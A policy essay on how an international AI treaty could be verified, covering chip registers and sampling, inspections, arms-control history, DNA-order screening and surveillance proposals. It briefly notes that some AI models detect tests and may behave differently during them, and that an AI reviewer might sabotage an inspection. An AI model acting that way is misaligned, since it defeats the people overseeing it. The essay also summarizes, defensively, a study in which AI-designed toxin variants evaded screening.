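Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, listing the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. States would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance so that inspectors could watch the transfer.

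A register does not make a state honest. As the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside verification. But a false entry gives inspectors something definite to disprove, and they can do so without looking at every chip. If a state has diverted a fraction f of its declared chips and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

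1 − (1 − f)^n

If a state has diverted 1 percent of its chips, inspectors who check 300 chips at random from its declared stock have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. The chance is almost the same whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million, so a larger stock requires almost no extra checks.

Sampling requires more checks when the diversion is small. A violator needs a certain number of chips, however large the national stock is. In a country with a million declared chips, the thousand that could break the draft treaty's training ban in a month are 0.1 percent of the total, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks. They would need about 160,000 to have the same chance of noticing the loss of 17 chips, one more than the treaty would leave unmonitored.

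Inspectors should draw the serial numbers only after the state has submitted the register, and they should see the chips before anyone can move replacements in from another site. They should also test that each chip works, because a violator could leave an empty casing in the rack. If a check detects a diverted chip only half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks, or 600. They should sample chips rather than buildings. If all the missing chips came from one of a hundred data centers, a team that picked one center at random would have a 1 percent chance of choosing it.

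Honest states will fail some checks as well. If clerks have recorded the wrong location for one chip in 200, a sample of 300 chips has a 78 percent chance of turning up at least one discrepancy. The parties therefore need to agree on how to resolve discrepancies before inspections begin, or the first inspection will probably cause a dispute.

None of this applies to chips that a state never declared, because inspectors can draw only serial numbers that are on the register. If a state declares a million chips and hides another 50,000, inspectors could find every declared chip in its place and learn nothing about the hidden ones.

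### Watching what declared chips do

Between inspections, the IAEA tracks declared nuclear material with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Chemical weapons inspectors stayed at destruction plants while the plants were operating. AI chips need closer monitoring than a sealed cask of nuclear material, because the same chip can run a permitted model and train a forbidden one on the same day without being moved.

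One way to tell training a model from running one is to limit the data links between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly receive questions and send answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. They think this is possible with minor changes to existing equipment. Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte per second, which is ample for text. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produces about 200 gigabytes of updates at each step. Sending them would take more than two days, and a run of 10,000 steps would take 63 years.

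This method has two weaknesses. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a way to train small models with about 500 times less communication. If it worked equally well for large models, it would reduce the 63 years to less than seven weeks, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on such techniques. Slow links also don't stop a single group of 128 H100s from training a model by itself. The group would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, and the limit for further training of an existing model in a little over three weeks.

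Inspectors would therefore also need accounts of computing time, much like the IAEA's accounts of plutonium. The operator would record what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of the jobs on a cluster that both sides trust. If the operator says the chips were running an old model, inspectors could give that model the same questions and should get the same answers, apart from small differences that engineers would have to control. Power meters would give an independent estimate of the total work. The accounts would have to be very exact. A center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If 3 percent of that time is unexplained, it is enough for about 9×10^23 FLOP, almost the amount the treaty would ban.

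Much of the current research is on devices that would keep these accounts automatically. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. Inspectors could add the taps and sensors to existing data centers. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress on mechanisms in chips and expected the best ones to take another two to five years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's network traffic. Inspectors would still have to work out from the recordings whether the cluster had complied.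 Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all such devices until research has advanced substantially.

Until then, people would do most of the checking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would be present wherever anyone trained a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, and the run could start only with written approval from both. Some AI companies are taking small steps toward this kind of access. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators offices, badges and continuing access like an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Admitting an evaluator of one's own choosing is much easier, though, than admitting a rival government's inspector. Chinese regulators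 can already inspect training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role while a model is in development.

If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch the chips off. Verifying that a data center is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that this fallback would let inspectors control any declared site, whatever the threshold.

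### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones, even though finding hidden chips is harder. None of the methods described so far can detect a covert project, meaning prohibited work at a site or by a group that inspectors do not know about.

Searchers can start from sales records or from the buildings themselves. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The owners of those chips may all be innocent, but the chips would be enough for a thousand clusters of a thousand each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's map of large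 data centers, built from public sources, covers only 15 percent of the chips.

Searching for data centers works well only for large ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A thousand chips need only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred fit into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning, and millions of businesses each use a similar amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them. If somebody is hiding them, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. They base the figure of 10,000 on one public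 study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for microscopic particles of enriched uranium, which can reveal past work even after a thorough cleaning. Chip inspectors have no equivalent test because chips leave no such residue. However, chips become obsolete. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, nobody can replenish a hidden stock, and a cluster they miss at the start will matter less each year, provided that the research limits also hold.

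Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in that state, which has no right to refuse. No member has done this in the 29 years since the convention took effect, even when several governments accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons. Demanding an inspection is a public accusation, so it invites a similar demand in return, and it embarrasses the accuser if the inspectors find nothing. It may also reveal how the accuser learned about the site.

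A quota of routine visits would avoid much of this difficulty. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, and neither had to allege anything to use them. The draft AI treaty requires an executive council to approve challenge inspections by consensus. If the United States or China could block a search of its own territory, challenge inspections would be of little use against the two states that matter most.

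Experts disagree sharply about whether verification is possible today, partly because they have different steps in mind. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff could make unapproved training extremely hard to hide. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist. AI Frontiers is probably right about laboratories that let inspectors in, and Harris about a government determined to conceal a project. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position, arguing that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In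 *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification now, before it knows whether it will need an agreement.

### Inspection and secrecy

States may refuse inspections even when they intend to comply. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never closed this gap, and they also disagreed on other points. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, and they went on to carry out more than a thousand.

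Suppose, as a made-up example, that seismographs recorded 70 tremors of uncertain cause a year and that five of them were secret tests. Seven random inspections would catch at least one test about 42 percent of the time, and three would do so about 20 percent of the time. Inspectors would need 66 random inspections to be certain of catching one. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but science alone could not settle how many visits were enough. Daley argues that both seven and three were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. For the Soviet Union, each additional visit also meant letting foreigners look around the country.

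Governments have good reason to fear spying by inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Data centers hold even more tempting secrets. An inspector who can read enough code to recognize a forbidden training run may also learn how to build the model, and a stolen model is as useful as the original. Daley adds that better AI would let inspectors detect more violations in the same data but also infer more secrets from it, which would give states reason to hand over less.

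Negotiators have sometimes found a compromise. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station inspectors outside the gates of a missile plant in the other country for up to 13 years. The inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the plant. Inspectors could similarly measure a data center's electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside. Scher and colleagues think this would provide clues but not enough assurance. Their proposed treaty would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as military data centers, with fewer foreigners and more automated checks. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government that planned to cheat would choose such a site.

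Automated checks could reduce the conflict if a device reported only whether the operator had complied. But both sides would have to trust the device, and each would suspect a back door in anything the other had made. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. Work on such tools could begin before governments agree on any limits.

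### Verifying limits on research

Research is harder to verify than training because it may need only a few people and a few chips. In June 2026 Scher considered three kinds of violator: a state running a secret project with excellent security; an established AI company, which is very capable but generally obeys the law; and an academic or small group that continues out of conviction, with little money and a small chance of a breakthrough. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, would make compliance more likely but are not verification in the usual sense.

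| Purpose | Number of mechanisms | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Mostly ready, but lie detection is unreliable |
| Monitoring declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, record-keeping, signed statements, automated code review | Human methods ready, automated ones need work |
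| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods, running only approved models | Mostly research |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous AI | 3 | Guarding models that can do AI research | Partial, and weak against states |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that hides an AI project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the other treaty members would have to fund the rewards. They might also have to offer asylum to informants and their families.

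Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each member of the staff has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, a project with 200 people has an 87 percent chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 people has an 18 percent chance. This formula, which is the same as for checking chips, assumes that people decide independently, but a government would select staff for loyalty and watch them.

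Interviews are also ready for use, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a frightened scientist may stay quiet with an official in the room. Polygraphs could add weak evidence at most. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow. If an interview or a tip pointed to a particular laboratory, inspectors could ask an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, for a search warrant.

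For established companies, Scher proposes full-time, on-site auditors, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Companies would also keep records for inspection, and at least five employees from different divisions might regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was taking place. American law already requires chief executives to certify financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for false statements. These measures would probably keep an ordinary company honest but do little against a competent conspiracy. Academics who continue forbidden research out of conviction may be easier to find than violators at companies, because some of them will publish their results.

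Most of the mechanisms that are not ready depend on knowing what a chip or a model is doing. Inspectors cannot yet prove which data a company used to train a model, or establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Chips that run only approved models would be useful, but copy protection for music and films, the closest precedent, has a poor record. One of the more promising ideas is to review the code of every training run on monitored clusters. A covert team may test new methods on a few hidden chips, but it will want a large cluster to use them at scale, and reviewers might then notice that its code contains an unpublished method.

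Interviews and whistleblower rewards will lose much of their value once AI systems do most of the research, because a covert project may then have no human staff to question or reward.

### A missed violation and a false accusation

A verification system can fail by missing a violation or by finding one that does not exist. The Soviet biological weapons program is the clearest case of a missed violation. The program expanded greatly in the 1970s, just as the convention banning such weapons came into force. Much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The convention had no inspectors, so a member that suspected a violation could do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

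The Soviet biological weapons program left evidence. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some leading Western scientists found the explanation plausible. An American-led team was able to show that the victims had been along a narrow path downwind of the laboratory, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had already described the program after defecting to Britain in 1989.

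This record is discouraging for plans that rely on whistleblowers. If Biopreparat employed 30,000 people for the 15 years before Pasechnik left, it produced one senior defector in 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 200 people would last more than 2,000 years before anyone reported it. Soviet scientists could not travel freely or claim a reward, so a modern whistleblower program should do much better, but a rate of 1 percent a year looks optimistic for a closed society. People also believed in a program that did not exist. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had thought the United States had a secret program until he visited American sites in December 1991.

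Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear center at Tuwaitha about twice a year in the 1980s. They found the declared material in order, but Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. Inspectors uncovered the full effort only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when they could go almost anywhere. In response, the IAEA adopted a model protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for undeclared work.

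UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons program by checking what had happened to its imports. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. After this, American and British officials tended to read any gap in Iraq's accounts as a sign of hidden weapons. When inspectors returned in late 2002, they made more than 700 visits in under four months and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. The American-led search that followed concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had carried out much of this destruction in secret and kept poor records of it.

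Human sources also misled governments. A US claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on an Iraqi exile, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. A program that offers large rewards and asylum will attract people like him as well as people like Pasechnik, so it needs investigators who can test their claims.

Both errors about Iraq came from misjudging how likely inspectors were to find a violation if one existed. In the 1980s, visits to declared buildings had almost no chance of revealing the secret program, so a clean report was almost no evidence of compliance. By 2003 the chance was much higher. Suppose that a government was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, and that inspectors had a 70 percent chance of finding them if they existed. By Bayes' rule, the government should still have been 73 percent sure after a clean report (0.9 × 0.3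 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1)). If a longer search had raised the chance of discovery to 95 percent, that figure would have fallen to 31 percent. Governments could make disputes over a clean report less likely by agreeing before the search how much it should count.

They could also insist on witnesses when a state destroys what it has promised to give up. Under the draft AI treaty, a broken or discarded chip counts as a working one until inspectors have seen its destruction and issued a certificate. Iraq had no such certificates for many of the weapons it destroyed in 1991, and in 2003 it still could not prove that they were gone.

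## Monitoring research and people with narrow AI

Inspectors can count chips and question scientists, but only software can read every order for DNA, every change to a program and every question typed into an AI model. Governments could use narrow AI to check the work of researchers or to watch whole populations. Checking research is much easier, and some companies that sell synthetic DNA have been doing it for about twenty years.

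### How companies screen DNA orders

When a company receives an order for synthetic DNA, its software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the proteins it would produce. If the resemblance passes a set threshold, a specialist decides whether the match is a real danger. The company also checks that the customer's institution is genuine and that the stated purpose is plausible, and it sometimes asks for a further written assurance, according to *CRC-Screen* (2026). Flagged orders are often legitimate, because researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests.

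The human steps are the expensive part of screening DNA orders. In 2009 two of the largest DNA manufacturers announced a cheaper system that compared orders with a prepared list, without a human expert. Critics thought it less effective, and the companies withdrew it within months (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). DNA has since become far cheaper, so a human check now makes up a larger share of the price. The materials for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and less than $1,000 today, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the American think tank IFP. AI can take over much of the customer check. In a study that IFP cites, AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate.

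A designer also has to decide how much the software should flag. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the developers of screening tools a standard set of sequences without telling them which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous ones, and that disagreements came largely from differences in the tools' definitions of danger or search methods. A wider definition catches more but creates more work. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* found that flagging dangerous sequences from outside the official list of controlled agents, as newer US guidance recommends, increased the number of flagged sequences 4.5-fold.

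### How many providers screen, and what the law requires

Nobody knows exactly what share of DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* gives the usual figure, that 80 percent of the industry belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. That figure probably describes production capacity, because the consortium has only a few dozen members and IFP's newer guide counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. The share of companies that belong is much lower, and the number of companies matters more for security because a malicious customer needs only one that doesn't screen. In 2025, IFP's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

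IFP wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030. In its model, coverage below about half achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly after that. If 80 percent of companies screened and each caught a dangerous order 90 percent of the time, a dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen company would be stopped 72 percent of the time. This is far below the 99.99 percent that a system might need against a million capable attackers. IFP relies on deterrence to make up some of the difference. Customers who cannot tell which companies screen would risk an investigation with every order, much as car thieves in the 1980s and 1990s could not tell which cars carried a hidden radio transmitter. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced the transmitters, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. This is encouraging, but car thieves want money and can get it in other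 ways. Someone who expects to die in the attack may be harder to deter.

American rules on screening DNA orders have changed repeatedly. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, later made screening a condition of federal research funding, and dropped that condition in mid-2025 before it had become established. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding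 for up to five years and can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that it also applies only to new benchtop machines, so the many already in use remain a risk. The same article quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who considers verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for its part. If IFP is right about deterrence, the list of certified suppliers is also a problem, because customers with bad intentions will know which companies to avoid. The list can hardly stay secret, since researchers have to know which suppliers are certified.

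A law covering every supplier would largely remove this problem within the United States. Senate bill S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill, and California is considering its own. Much of the industry wants such a law. Gammack, who heads a synthesis company, complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that competitors who skip screening may win the order. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also asked Congress in an open letter to act, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

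*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening to some foreign companies without a treaty, because those companies want access to the US market. IFP spoke to a German provider that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand are also moving toward mandatory screening. But a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, compared with a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. Even if all three required screening and every company complied, only about 70 percent of these companies would be covered, so IFP's target also depends on smaller producers.

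### Testing the tools on AI-designed proteins

Comparison with a database works best when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one. AI programs for protein design can produce new versions of a known protein that screening tools might not recognize. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science*, tested this. The researchers used freely available software to design about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the tools that synthesis companies use.

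The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants, Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports. One tool missed more than three quarters of them. For some variants of ricin, detection fell to zero, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The researchers kept the weakness secret while they and the tools' developers wrote a software fix. After the fix, the tools caught an average of 97 percent of the variants most likely to work like the original protein, according to the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* retested four of the improved tools in a harder exercise and found that two were already robust and the other two improved after further upgrades.

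The 97 percent is good news, but the study has two limits. Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers estimated by computer which variants would work. Many of the 72 proteins are poisons, which harm the people exposed to them but do not spread from person to person, so the study doesn't measure how often screening would stop a pandemic virus. A friendly team found the flaw first, and the developers could repair it with an update. The most useful lesson for a designer may be that a control system needs people whose permanent job is to look for the next flaw. NIST is supposed to take on this job under the new American policy.

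### Reviewing code, papers and questions to AI models

DNA orders are short, standardized and easy for a computer to compare with a list. Research is longer, more varied and harder to check, but AI systems can now read it. Demand for such review is growing. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that a US policy of July 2026 requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research for certain dangerous outcomes, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The policy leaves this work to human reviewers, who would welcome a first reading by software.

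Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could examine all the code, experiment logs and internal documents of a company capable of forbidden AI research. It would report only that a particular program contained, say, a new training algorithm, so foreign inspectors would never see the code. Developers could adapt the AI tools that programmers already use to look for bugs and security flaws.

Reviewing papers before publication would be easier still, because there are relatively few of them. PubMed alone adds more than a million records a year, so if an AI reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless paper in a thousand, experts would have to read somewhat more than a thousand extra papers, which a small office could manage. Researchers could also register their plans in advance, so that reviewers could warn of dangers before the work was done, although it is hard to predict where research will lead. The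 United States has some precedents for censoring research, including a 1951 law that lets the government keep a patent application secret. But Bostrom notes that a public argument over whether journals should print certain results on avian flu made those results better known. Review would also miss covert projects, which have no reason to submit their papers.

Reviewing what people ask AI models might catch a dangerous project earlier. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, so a person who lacks the skill to make a pathogen is likely to ask one for help. AI companies already run classifiers, which are small models that sort permitted requests from forbidden ones. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise 2.5 million false alarms daily.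 That error rate is tolerable only because the usual response is to refuse an answer, and it would make the system unworkable if each alarm led to a police visit.

Users can also disguise their requests, and the classifiers run only on computers the company controls. Anyone can download a capable model and run it on private chips. As Scher points out, running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if nearly every suitable cluster in the world had a classifier. When someone runs a model privately, the DNA order may be the first step visible to outsiders, which is a good reason not to rely on one kind of monitoring.

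### Proving that the review took place

A company can easily add AI research to the list of topics its classifiers block. Scher expects it to be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifiers cover everything. The inspector has to know that the company submitted every item, that the agreed reviewer examined each one, and that the reviewer was sound.

DNA screening offers a partial solution. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a free system that returns each decision with a signed and timestamped record confirming that it checked the order against a particular version of its database. A code reviewer could issue the same kind of receipt, but it would provide no evidence about any other program the company withheld from review.

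The new American rule for benchtop DNA machines deals with this more directly. The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The owner then cannot get the DNA without going through the review, unless someone has tampered with the machine. An AI chip that ran only programs with a valid receipt would work the same way, but engineers have not yet made such chips secure enough to withstand a determined government, and no similar control is possible for ideas worked out on a whiteboard.

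The reviewer's soundness is the hardest thing to establish. Scher wants assurance that the AI is skilled enough, that users cannot trick it into approving forbidden work, and that it is not trying to sabotage the inspection. To test the reviewer, inspectors could plant violations among the real submissions. If they planted 300 and it caught them all, they could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind. But a violator would look for a kind the inspectors had not thought of, and some AI models can detect a test and may behave differently during it.

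One remedy would be to require approval from two reviewers, one built by each of two rival governments. If each missed 5 percent of violations and their errors were unrelated, only one violation in 400 would pass both. Their errors would probably be somewhat related, since developers everywhere train models on similar data. Requiring both approvals would still protect each government if the other had secretly instructed its reviewer to approve violations. It would not address secret data centers, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge.

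### The High-tech Panopticon

Where there is no material, machine or laboratory to inspect, the system has to monitor people. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon is the most detailed description of such a system. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It sends encrypted video and sound to a data center, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers.

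Bostrom calculated that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, it would cost about $1.16 trillion a year, or 0.9 percent of world output of roughly $125 trillion at market exchange rates. The same method would have given about 1.2 percent in 2019, so Bostrom was presumably adjusting for the lower prices in poor countries. The total is less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. But in the poorest countries, where output per person is around $500 a year, $140 is more than a quarter of that output. Rich countries would have to pay for coverage there, because a system with gaps would not serve its purpose.

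The $140 figure is based on assumed future prices, and the cost of human reviewers could make it too low. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a month, or about once every 480 waking hours, and an officer took ten minutes to review each recording, the monitoring stations would need more than nine million officers. With one false alarm per person a year, they would need about 770,000.

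Bostrom adds that the Panopticon might save money overall, because it would also nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. This argument fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which does not argue for using surveillance against ordinary crime. The savings depend on the authorities using the tags against shoplifters and burglars as well, and a system used that broadly would be harder to limit.

A cheaper version would put tags only on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Bostrom also mentions barring suspects from the equipment they would need, which is the mildest of these measures and resembles what DNA suppliers already do. The most extreme is preventive imprisonment of anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.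 He presents this as a prediction about frightened people, not as a recommendation. He also warns that people who know that everything is recorded may become guarded and conventional.

### The Narrow AI Nanny

The Panopticon is a design for a surveillance system and does not explain how the whole world would come to accept it. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* describes one way such a system could be imposed. A state first uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all others and confirms that it has succeeded. It then takes control of the world, sets up a global "AI Police" to watch for dangerous research in AI and biology, and finally bans advanced AI or develops it slowly by some safer path.

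Turchin thinks the advantage would most probably arise inside the intelligence service of a nuclear power, and names the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Chinese government as the most likely candidates. An intelligence service has money, secret data and the freedom to use published research without publishing its own. The best advantage would be in information, because a service that could read its rivals' secrets would know where their weapons were and could be sure they had nothing comparable. It could then turn the same tools into the AI Police, which would do what intelligence agencies do today but without blind spots. AI that was only good at planning a nuclear war would be of little use for police work afterward.

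Turchin calls the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and does not recommend it. A state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war. If it won, it might become totalitarian and corrupt and eventually collapse, and people fighting against it might turn to catastrophic terrorism. The state would probably have acted for nationalist reasons and might not care much about preventing global risks. Turchin also worries that a centralized police system tends to have a blind spot at its own center, and suggests that some form of mutual transparency might avoid this. He would much prefer a UN committee for preventing global risks, but thinks it would also need an AI Police.

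The plan has two further problems. Turchin estimates that a decisive advantage might last no more than a year, but a worldwide surveillance system takes years to build, so rivals could recover before it was finished. The plan also assumed, in 2018, that narrow AI would keep advancing while general AI lagged behind. Since then, the most rapid progress has come from general-purpose models. A state seeking a decisive advantage today would more likely use those, and would then have to control the AI, a problem the Narrow AI Nanny was supposed to avoid.

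### Why most alarms would be false

Whoever owns the system, it has to pick out a few plotters among billions of people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or one in a million, are plotting a catastrophe, and that the software flags 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. These error rates would be remarkably good for any test of human intentions.

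The software flags 7,920 plotters and misses 80. It also flags 0.1 percent of nearly 8 billion innocent people, which is about 8 million, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter it catches. A flagged person is about a thousand times more likely to be a plotter than a random person, but the chance is still only about one in a thousand.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
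|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 | 50% |

Bostrom imagines a terrified public accepting a hundred innocent people per plotter. To reach even that ratio, the software would have to make a tenth as many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, an alarm can justify a closer look but not an arrest.

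Taking a closer look at 8 million people may be more practical than it sounds. If each case took an investigator two working days, the work would occupy about 70,000 investigators for a year, which the world could afford. But this holds only if the software makes its errors once. If it wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of people every day, there would be almost 3 billion cases a year. If it kept flagging the same people, perhaps chemists and farmers who buy fertilizer, the total would stay at 8 million, but those people would live under permanent suspicion. A false-alarm rate for such a system should therefore come with the period it covers.

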